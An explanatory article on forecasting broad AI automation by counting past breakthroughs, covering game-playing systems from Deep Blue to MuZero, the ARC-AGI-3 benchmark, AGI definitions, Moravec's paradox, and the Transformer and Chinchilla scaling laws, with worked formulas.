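# Past AI breakthroughs and estimates of how many remain before broad automation

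## What is being counted: broad automation, capabilities and insights

Artificial intelligence (AI) has gained abilities unevenly. Computers beat the best human chess players long before any program could hold a conversation, and chatbots wrote fluent essays while robots still struggled to clean a house. Some researchers use this history to forecast *broad automation*, meaning AI that does most of the work people now do for pay. They list the abilities such a system would need, cross off those AI already has, and estimate how long the rest will take if they arrive at the same pace as the earlier ones.

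In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil asked how many core "competences" AI systems need before they have a very broad economic impact, and how many they had gained over the past ten or fifteen years. Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed with him, called each gain an "unlock". Both had worked on AI forecasts at the research institute Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Counting is appealing partly because the more direct trend, the share of the economy that AI has automated, is of little help. Erdil observed that this share was so small that extending the trend would put full automation centuries away, a conclusion he and Besiroglu both reject.

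### The estimate in its general form

The estimate has three parts: the number of competences that broad automation requires, the number already gained, and the average interval between gains.

*Years remaining = (competences required − competences gained) × average years between gains*

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster decides that broad automation requires eight competences and that AI gained five of them over the past twenty years. That is an average of one every four years, so the forecaster estimates that the remaining three will take twelve years.

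Since the interval is the length of the record divided by the number of gains, the estimate equals the length of the record multiplied by the ratio of remaining gaps to past gains, which here is 20 × 3/5 = 12 years. If the categories seem too coarse, a forecaster can split every competence in two, and the resulting ten gains and six gaps still give twelve years. But people tend to see more detail in problems they have not solved, and a forecaster who splits only the missing competences gets six gaps against five gains, or twenty-four years. The estimate also depends on when the record starts. If the same five gains are spread over twenty-five years, the interval rises to five years and the estimate to fifteen.

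The formula also assumes that the competences are roughly equal in difficulty, that they arrive one after another, and that whatever produced the earlier gains will continue at the same rate. That last assumption has led some forecasters to measure the interval in computing power instead of years.

### Networks, training and compute

Nearly all the systems in the recent record are *neural networks*, which use large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in connected layers to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a March 2025 article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), describes how developers train them. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds data into the network, compares its prediction with the real answer, and adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction should be slightly better.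 The developer repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. For a language model, the data is mostly internet text and the task is to predict missing text.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. A developer might give the model a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, let it write out a chain of reasoning, and, if the answer is right, adjust the parameters to make that chain more likely. The method only works if the model sometimes succeeds, which 80,000 Hours gives as one reason it did little for reasoning in language models before 2023. The reward can also come from human raters who judge which of several answers is the most useful.

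*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The numbers are so large that researchers describe their growth in *orders of magnitude*, each a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the era of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). At exactly fourfold a year, it grows by an order of magnitude about every twenty months.

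The invented example can also be measured in compute. If the five gains came over ten orders of magnitude of compute, each took two on average, and the remaining three would take six more, a millionfold increase. That would take ten years if compute grew fourfold a year, or twenty if it doubled each year. Counting in compute rather than years makes this dependence explicit, but it requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow.

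A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score different models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and others mostly cannot, even after half an hour with a search engine. Benchmarks provide much of the evidence that AI has gained a competence, but less about how many it still lacks. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, points out that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, so anyone who extends a trend towards that goal must first choose which trend to use.

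### Capability advances and insights

"Breakthrough" can mean either a capability advance or an insight. A *capability advance* enables AI to do a class of tasks it could not do before. For example, no program could play the board game Go at a high level for decades, but programs eventually beat the best professionals. An *insight* is a new idea or method, such as the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The Transformer performed no job by itself, but developers later used it to build systems for translation, conversation and programming.

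Insights and capability advances do not correspond one to one, and in computer vision they came decades apart. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recalls in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that performance at recognising objects in images rose sharply around 2012 and 2013, although researchers had largely established the scientific ideas behind it in the 1980s. They had lacked fast hardware, and only began to use graphics chips for AI around the time of the jump. A count of insights would therefore date this breakthrough about three decades earlier than a count of capabilities would.

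Capabilities can also advance by scaling up existing techniques. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Four years later, GPT-4 could pass college entrance exams. 80,000 Hours attributes most of that improvement to applying far more computing power to the same techniques. A single advance may also depend on a lot of earlier work. Patel suggested to his guests that reasoning had turned out to be easy, since developers had added it to language models with a small amount of extra training. Besiroglu answered that it looked easy only in hindsight. Someone building a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to learn how to train on tens of thousands of chips, gather trillions of words of text, and make the model cheap enough to run for the training to finish.

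Estimates of the interval between advances differ because they count different things. Besiroglu counts capability advances and gets roughly one every three years. 80,000 Hours counts "drivers" of progress, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning or the software that lets a model use tools, and finds a new one every one or two years. The same article puts more fundamental advances, such as the Transformer or deep learning itself, at about one every ten years. These estimates cover heavily overlapping periods and do not contradict one another.

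Combining these counts can mislead. A forecaster who believes that three competences are missing could multiply by the ten-year interval between fundamental advances and get thirty years, or by the interval between drivers and get three to six years. Neither result means much unless the forecaster can also say how many fundamental advances or drivers a missing competence takes, which may be several or none.

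### Three finish lines

The number of competences required depends on what they are required for, and forecasters use at least three finish lines.

One is the automation of all remote work. Epoch AI defines remote work as work that people can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. When Patel asked for a date, Besiroglu replied that it depended on whether the system had to do everything that can be done remotely or only most of it, and Erdil specified "literally everything". This milestone does not require physical tasks. When Erdil protested that he could not ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, to pick up a cup and put it somewhere else, Patel reminded him that they were discussing remote work, and Erdil gave booking flights as his example instead.

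Another finish line is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), broadly a system that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a good deal in strictness:

- 80,000 Hours means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.
- The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, asks for enough intelligence to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.
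- Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a harder test. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

An AI that did most office jobs adequately might meet Alexander's standard but fail the institute's test in every occupation. Comparisons between forecasters often ignore such differences. FutureSearch tracks how a group of forecasters change their minds. It uses one definition for all of them (most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans) and concedes that this doesn't closely match what some of them mean.

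AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can matter. They define "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. In the December 2024 survey, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis, the researchers' estimates gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation of labor by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts does not know why it is so wide, but thinks the definitions and the way of asking explain part of it.

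The remaining endpoint is a large rise in economic growth. Erdil spoke loosely of a tenfold acceleration. Economists who discuss "explosive growth" often mean that world output grows by more than 30% a year. Epoch AI contrasts that figure with economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. It is hard to derive a list of abilities from growth, because growth is an outcome. In the most modest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work but still adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030.

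The invented record has five gains in twenty years, or one every four years. If the eight competences on the original list are enough for all remote work, three remain, and at that pace automating remote work is twelve years away. A strict definition of AGI might add a ninth, such as the judgement that separates very good professionals from average ones, which would put AGI sixteen years away. If growth depends on factories and building sites, the list might also need dexterity and physical perception, which would make eleven and put faster growth twenty-four years away.

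Fast growth need not be the last milestone, however. Epoch AI calculates that automating remote work alone would double the American economy on pessimistic assumptions and multiply it more than tenfold on optimistic ones. The difference depends on how easily remote work can substitute for in-person work. If it substitutes easily, fast growth may require few competences beyond those for remote work, so the two milestones may nearly coincide. Even so, a tenfold expansion over a decade means growth of about 26% a year, short of the 30% threshold.

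Most of these writers use "remote-work automation" and "AGI" to describe what AI could do, whereas broad automation describes what it actually does. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years. A count of competences can at best be used to estimate when the gap begins.

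### Moravec's paradox

Counting past breakthroughs to estimate how many remain assumes that past gains are representative of future ones. The best-known reason to doubt this is *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which few people can do, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which anyone can do. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

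Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract thought only briefly, so the brain is very efficient at seeing and moving and rather clumsy at abstract thought. Erdil thinks age alone is not enough, since basic communication is also old and computers communicate far faster than people do. In his view, a skill is hard to automate if it is old and being better at it also greatly improved survival or reproduction. If he is right, the abilities AI gained early were disproportionately the easy ones, and the average interval between them would be too short an estimate for the rest.

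Narayanan does not accept the premise. AI as Normal Technology argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers seldom discuss these tasks, and the ones that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they fit the paradox almost by definition. He adds that people used to cite vision as a standard example of a problem that was hard for machines, but stopped after machine vision improved sharply in 2012 and 2013.

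## Game-playing, from Atari to unfamiliar games

By Moravec's account, abstract tasks such as chess and Go should be easier for machines than seeing or walking. Erdil similarly told Patel that many of the milestones AI passed early, including chess and Go, were feats of complex reasoning. For a forecaster who counts competences, the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each victory. A program that beats the world's best Go player may have gained the ability to play Go, the ability to play board games, or something closer to general planning.

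### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Engineers and their grandmaster advisers built chess knowledge into IBM's computer Deep Blue, whereas the game systems of the 2010s acquired most of their knowledge through learning. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, started with Atari video games. Its program DQN received only the screen pixels and the score, and learned by trial and reward which joystick action to take. DeepMind used the same design for 49 games but trained a separate network for each one.

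| System | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM) | Chess | May 1997: beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| DQN (DeepMind) | 49 Atari games | February 2015: more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games |
| AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Go | October 2015: beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0; March 2016: beat Lee Sedol 4–1; May 2017: beat top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Chess, shogi, Go | December 2017: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish; 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo; 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero |
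| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | StarCraft II | December 2018: beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0; October 2019: ranked above 99.8% of players on the official ladder |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Dota 2 | April 2019: beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 |
| MuZero (DeepMind) | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | November 2019: matched AlphaZero at the board games without being given the rules |

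The developers supplied less human knowledge as the series went on. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, whereas AlphaZero started from the rules alone. MuZero started without even the rules, so it learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched through those predictions.

Some of these victories need qualification. Fan Hui won two of five informal games against AlphaGo, played with less time per move. Miles Brundage says in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that the press often left this out. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish was handicapped in its 2017 match against AlphaZero, but AlphaZero then won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published a year later. OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters, and OpenAI estimated its training at about 45,000 years of play.

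Progress on Atari was also less even than the averages suggest. Brundage calculated in early 2016 that the mean score across games was already about six times the human level, and that only a few games were still below human level. But it took until 2020 for an agent, DeepMind's Agent57, to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set, as AI Impacts noted at the time. Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things right before scoring at all, was among the games that took longest.

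### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns from it

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network assigns each legal move in a position a probability, based on how promising the move looks before any search. It also rates the position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is.

The search improves on this initial estimate by running many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network assigns that position a value, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. The technique is called *Monte Carlo tree search* because older Go programs estimated a position's value by playing random moves from it until the game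 ended.

At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest score on this rule:

*Score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)*

Here Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely visited. The second term is large for a move that the network gives a high probability or that the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the search visits that move more often.

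Suppose a position has two candidate moves, A and B, and c is 1. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The search has visited A fifteen times, with an average value of 0.25, and B once, with a value of 0.06.

- A: 0.25 + 0.8 × √16 / (1 + 15) = 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45
- B: 0.06 + 0.2 × √16 / (1 + 1) = 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46

The search therefore tries B next, although A has both the higher probability and the higher average. If the new simulation through B returns a value of 0.50, B's average rises to 0.28 and its score to about 0.55, so the search follows B again. If it returns −0.30, B's average falls to −0.12. The search then goes back to A and, if A's average holds steady, does not try B again until the position has had about fifty visits.

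In training, AlphaZero played both sides of each game. It ran 800 simulations before each move and then chose a move according to how often the search had visited each one. It used every position from the finished games to adjust the network, bringing its move probabilities closer to the share of visits the search had given each move and its value estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guided the search in the next games. The network's parameters were random at first, and so was the play, but the network could improve because the search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone.

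A good initial judgment of a position also greatly reduces how much a program needs to search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that the program searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

The procedure needs an exact simulator of the game, an undisputed result, and the ability to play millions of games at little cost. Board games meet all three requirements, but most paid work does not.

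### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

If an advance can arrive decades ahead of the trend, the average interval between past advances is a poor guide to when the next will come. After the Fan Hui match, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had expected such a result to take at least another decade.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years it puts progress ahead of the earlier trend. In its example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump puts it 95 years ahead. AI Impacts treats a jump of more than ten years as substantial. It examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found a substantial jump in 20 of them.

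Neither of the two AI trends in Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) showed a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and that the most notable departure, in 2008, was worth only four years of progress. In image recognition, Grace wrote that the 2012 network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in accuracy, but that comparison is weak because the competition had only two years of earlier results.

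The study's completed cases do not include Go, so they cannot settle the question about AlphaGo. AI Impacts has not investigated AlphaZero either. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it asks whether anyone had put much effort into getting one system to play several games, since a sudden improvement would be less surprising if nobody had.

Progress in Go was slow over the long run. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 but did not reach the level of the best players until 2017. Slow progress overall can still include a jump near the end. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander calls AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs and contrasts it with the gradual rise of chess engines.

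Brundage, writing the day before the match with Lee Sedol, was less sure, because AlphaGo had far more hardware than its rivals. Its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs, although Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs. On 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

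AlphaGo's success was also less unexpected than the talk of a lost decade implied. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Brundage acknowledges that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams with small machines.

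Part of AlphaGo's lead seems to have come from DeepMind's decision to put 15 to 20 people and a very large cluster on a problem that only one or two programmers at a time had worked on before. The date of an advance depends on when somebody chooses to pay for it as well as on how hard the problem is, which complicates any count of breakthroughs.

### From board games to mathematics

AlphaZero succeeded at three games, using a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Only the design and the training procedure carried over between games. Brundage drew the same distinction in 2016, describing progress up to then as general approaches for building narrow systems.

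More complicated games did not remove this limit. When Patel suggested that winning at StarCraft showed an ability to pursue long-term goals, Erdil agreed that it did, but only within a very specific environment. He compared it to a program that reacts to one kind of video feed, which is little evidence that the program could handle whatever a camera might show.

Erdil also used AlphaZero as a warning about language models. He said it impressed people because it learned without human examples, but it did not work very well when researchers applied it to mathematics and other domains. Besiroglu added that someone could once have called AlphaZero a miniature AGI that only needed training on text, but that such training would not have worked.

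Mathematics lacks several features that make self-play easy in games. It has no opponent that improves along with the learner, the choice of next steps is unlimited, and there is no automatic signal of whether an attempt succeeded. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, provides that signal because a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. But mathematicians had written relatively little in Lean, so a system that learned by attempting problems would soon have run out of them.

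DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, used a language model to overcome the shortage. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean statements. The training set contained 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof then learned much as AlphaZero had, with proof steps in place of moves and the Lean checker in place of the final result. For an especially hard problem, it generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

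At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, performing at silver-medal level. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines tree search with informal reasoning, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Aristotle has also produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

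Erdil's account therefore fits AlphaZero on its own but not its method combined with a language model, as in AlphaProof, which was already public when he spoke. The episode still partly supports his caution, because the transfer took more than six years and depended on language modelling, a separate advance that had not come out of work on games. A forecaster in 2017 who assumed that mathematics would soon follow from Go would have been right about the technique but would have underestimated how much else was needed.

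### Pokémon and other familiar games

Erdil proposed a harder test of general skill at games, in which an AI must download an ordinary game released in the current year and play it without preparation. Most such games are not difficult for people. In 2025 he thought AI was still very far from doing this.

Language models made such a test possible because a model that can read a description of the screen and name a button can attempt almost any game without training on it. Patel mentioned Claude playing Pokémon Red, which Anthropic had not specifically trained it to do. Erdil thought the attempt showed a gap between what Claude knew and what it could do. The internet is full of advice about Pokémon, and Claude could probably have told a player how to get through Mount Moon, an early cave, but its own character was stuck there for 48 hours.

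Newer models have got much further. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the game Claude had struggled with, using only images of the screen. The same model beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer, and completed the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. These results are evidence that language models can turn knowledge of a game into competent play. They are weaker evidence that the models can play unfamiliar games well, because players have written at length about all three games.

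### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to remove the help that written guides provide. It consists of small, abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that finds the solution by chance after thousands of attempts earns little credit.

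ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who between them solved every game. But OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that the foundation does not publish, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results come from the foundation's Standard *harness*, the software that shows a model the game state and relays its moves. Each model gets the same minimal interface and must select what to record for later.

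Astra scored 99.9% the same day on a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. OpenAI had explained in July that its models reason privately before they act, and that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, leaving only the record of moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted its oldest part. A model could therefore work out how a lever behaved and have to work it out again on the next turn. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises a long record instead of deleting part of it.

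After Astra's release, the headline comparison was between its 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With both models on that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Memory explains much of the difference between Astra's two scores. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, higher than its score at maximum effort on the Standard harness. When OpenAI gave Sol, the earlier model, similar memory features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, far below Astra's score with them on the unpublished games. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ, but it suggests that the newer model and the better memory both contributed a good deal.

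Both scores help in estimating what AI still lacks. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness, where Astra still falls well short. But an employer who wants a task done would use whatever memory features the developer sells, and the gap on this benchmark has almost closed when Astra uses them. With these features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

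DeepMind's engineers had to supply AlphaZero with both a search program and the rules of each game. Astra did some of this work itself in a separate test that allowed it to write and run code, building search programs and models of the rules for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so the test is not a comparison between Astra and people.

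ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Commercial games come closer to Erdil's standard because they are longer and were not built as tests. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the cutoff date of the model's training data.

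Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a game that players had already written a great deal about. Besiroglu's proposed test was for a system to play an unseen game to the end, one with little training data and perhaps no earlier version discussed online. A single daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2 falls short of that, though it comes much closer than Claude did in Mount Moon the year before.

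## Language modelling, from the Transformer to ChatGPT

The language models that later played Pokémon and helped prove theorems grew out of work on a much narrower task, predicting the next word of a text. In 2017 the best-known success of neural networks with text was translation. By 2023 a single model could hold a conversation, write code and pass college entrance exams. A forecaster could count the progress of those six years as one breakthrough, the Transformer, or as half a dozen.

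### Predicting the next word

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

The *loss* measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 10%, the loss is 2.30. Developers train the model to reduce its average loss over a large body of text.

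Achieving a low loss requires more than grammar. Predicting well after "The capital of Hungary is" requires a fact, and after "17 + 25 =" it requires addition. The next word in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on as much text as they can collect.

### The Transformer

Before 2017, most leading language systems were *recurrent* networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a running summary after each. Each update depends on the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. Information from the start of a long passage must also survive many updates to affect how the network processes the end.

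Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept a component called *attention*, which lets each token use information directly from the others. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every token's key to score how relevant each one is, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the weighted average of all the values.

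In the sentence "Because the ball was flat, the dog ignored it," the query for "it" might score 3 against "ball", 1 against "dog" and −5 or lower against every other word. The network raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives about 20.1 for "ball", 2.7 for "dog" and almost nothing for the rest, and divides by the total. "Ball" receives 88% of the weight and "dog" 12%, so the network represents "it" mostly with information about the ball. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values until weights like these help the predictions, so nobody has to write rules for pronouns.

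The original Transformer ran eight sets of these comparisons side by side in each layer. Because the comparisons within a layer don't depend on one another, the network could use parallel hardware much better than an LSTM. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation, measured by overlap with human translations. The best earlier system in the team's comparison, a combination of several networks, scored 41.3 and used about fifty times as much training compute.

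Earlier translation systems had already used attention, combined with either recurrence or convolution, an operation that processes neighbouring words together. The Transformer was new in using attention without either of them.

### Learning from a few examples

OpenAI built its GPT models from the half of the Transformer that generates text. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 570 gigabytes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes the two models as functionally similar.

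GPT-2 could attempt some tasks, such as summarising, without special training for them. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would continue with the French. The examples affected only the text that followed them and left the model's parameters unchanged. Researchers call this ability *few-shot learning*. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it was mostly absent in GPT-2. On some tasks, GPT-3 beat models trained specifically for them on far more examples, although not on SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two well-known tests of language understanding.

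*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens each. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. Few-shot learning was therefore a capability advance that came mainly from scale.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect a larger model to be worth its cost. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) showed that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers increase model size, training text and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth and width made little difference.

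The OpenAI team advised using most additional compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

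| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

For about two years, some of the best-funded laboratories had been training models that were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the error mostly to OpenAI's use of small models in its experiments and its exclusion of the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These parameters make up a large share of the total in a small model.

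The Chinchilla team summarised its results in a formula:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the additional loss from its limited training text. The team estimated A, B, E, α and β from its experiments.

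With the corrected constants discussed below, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.2, to reach 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss then falls to 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

Ten times the compute reduces the total loss by less than 3%, but that total includes E, which no amount of compute can reduce. The reducible part falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, and another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left. The model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and it can never exceed 16.2%.

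This calculation uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, which are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind had originally published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with DeepMind's constants fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused much of the misfit. The DeepMind team also confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because of how it combined the errors. DeepMind's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The new constants imply about 20.

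In the worked example, the original unrounded constants would have predicted a drop of 0.067 instead of 0.053. Estimates of the floor are still changing, and the refits in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) put E at about 1.89 to 1.91. The ratio has been more stable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still gets roughly 20 under three different ways of counting the parameters. Developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

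### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A forecaster can use the formula to predict that a model will reach a loss of 1.92, but not which abilities it will have that a model at 1.97 lacks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

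In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 50% to 80%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, and at 95% it reaches 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden leap when researchers mark only whole answers.

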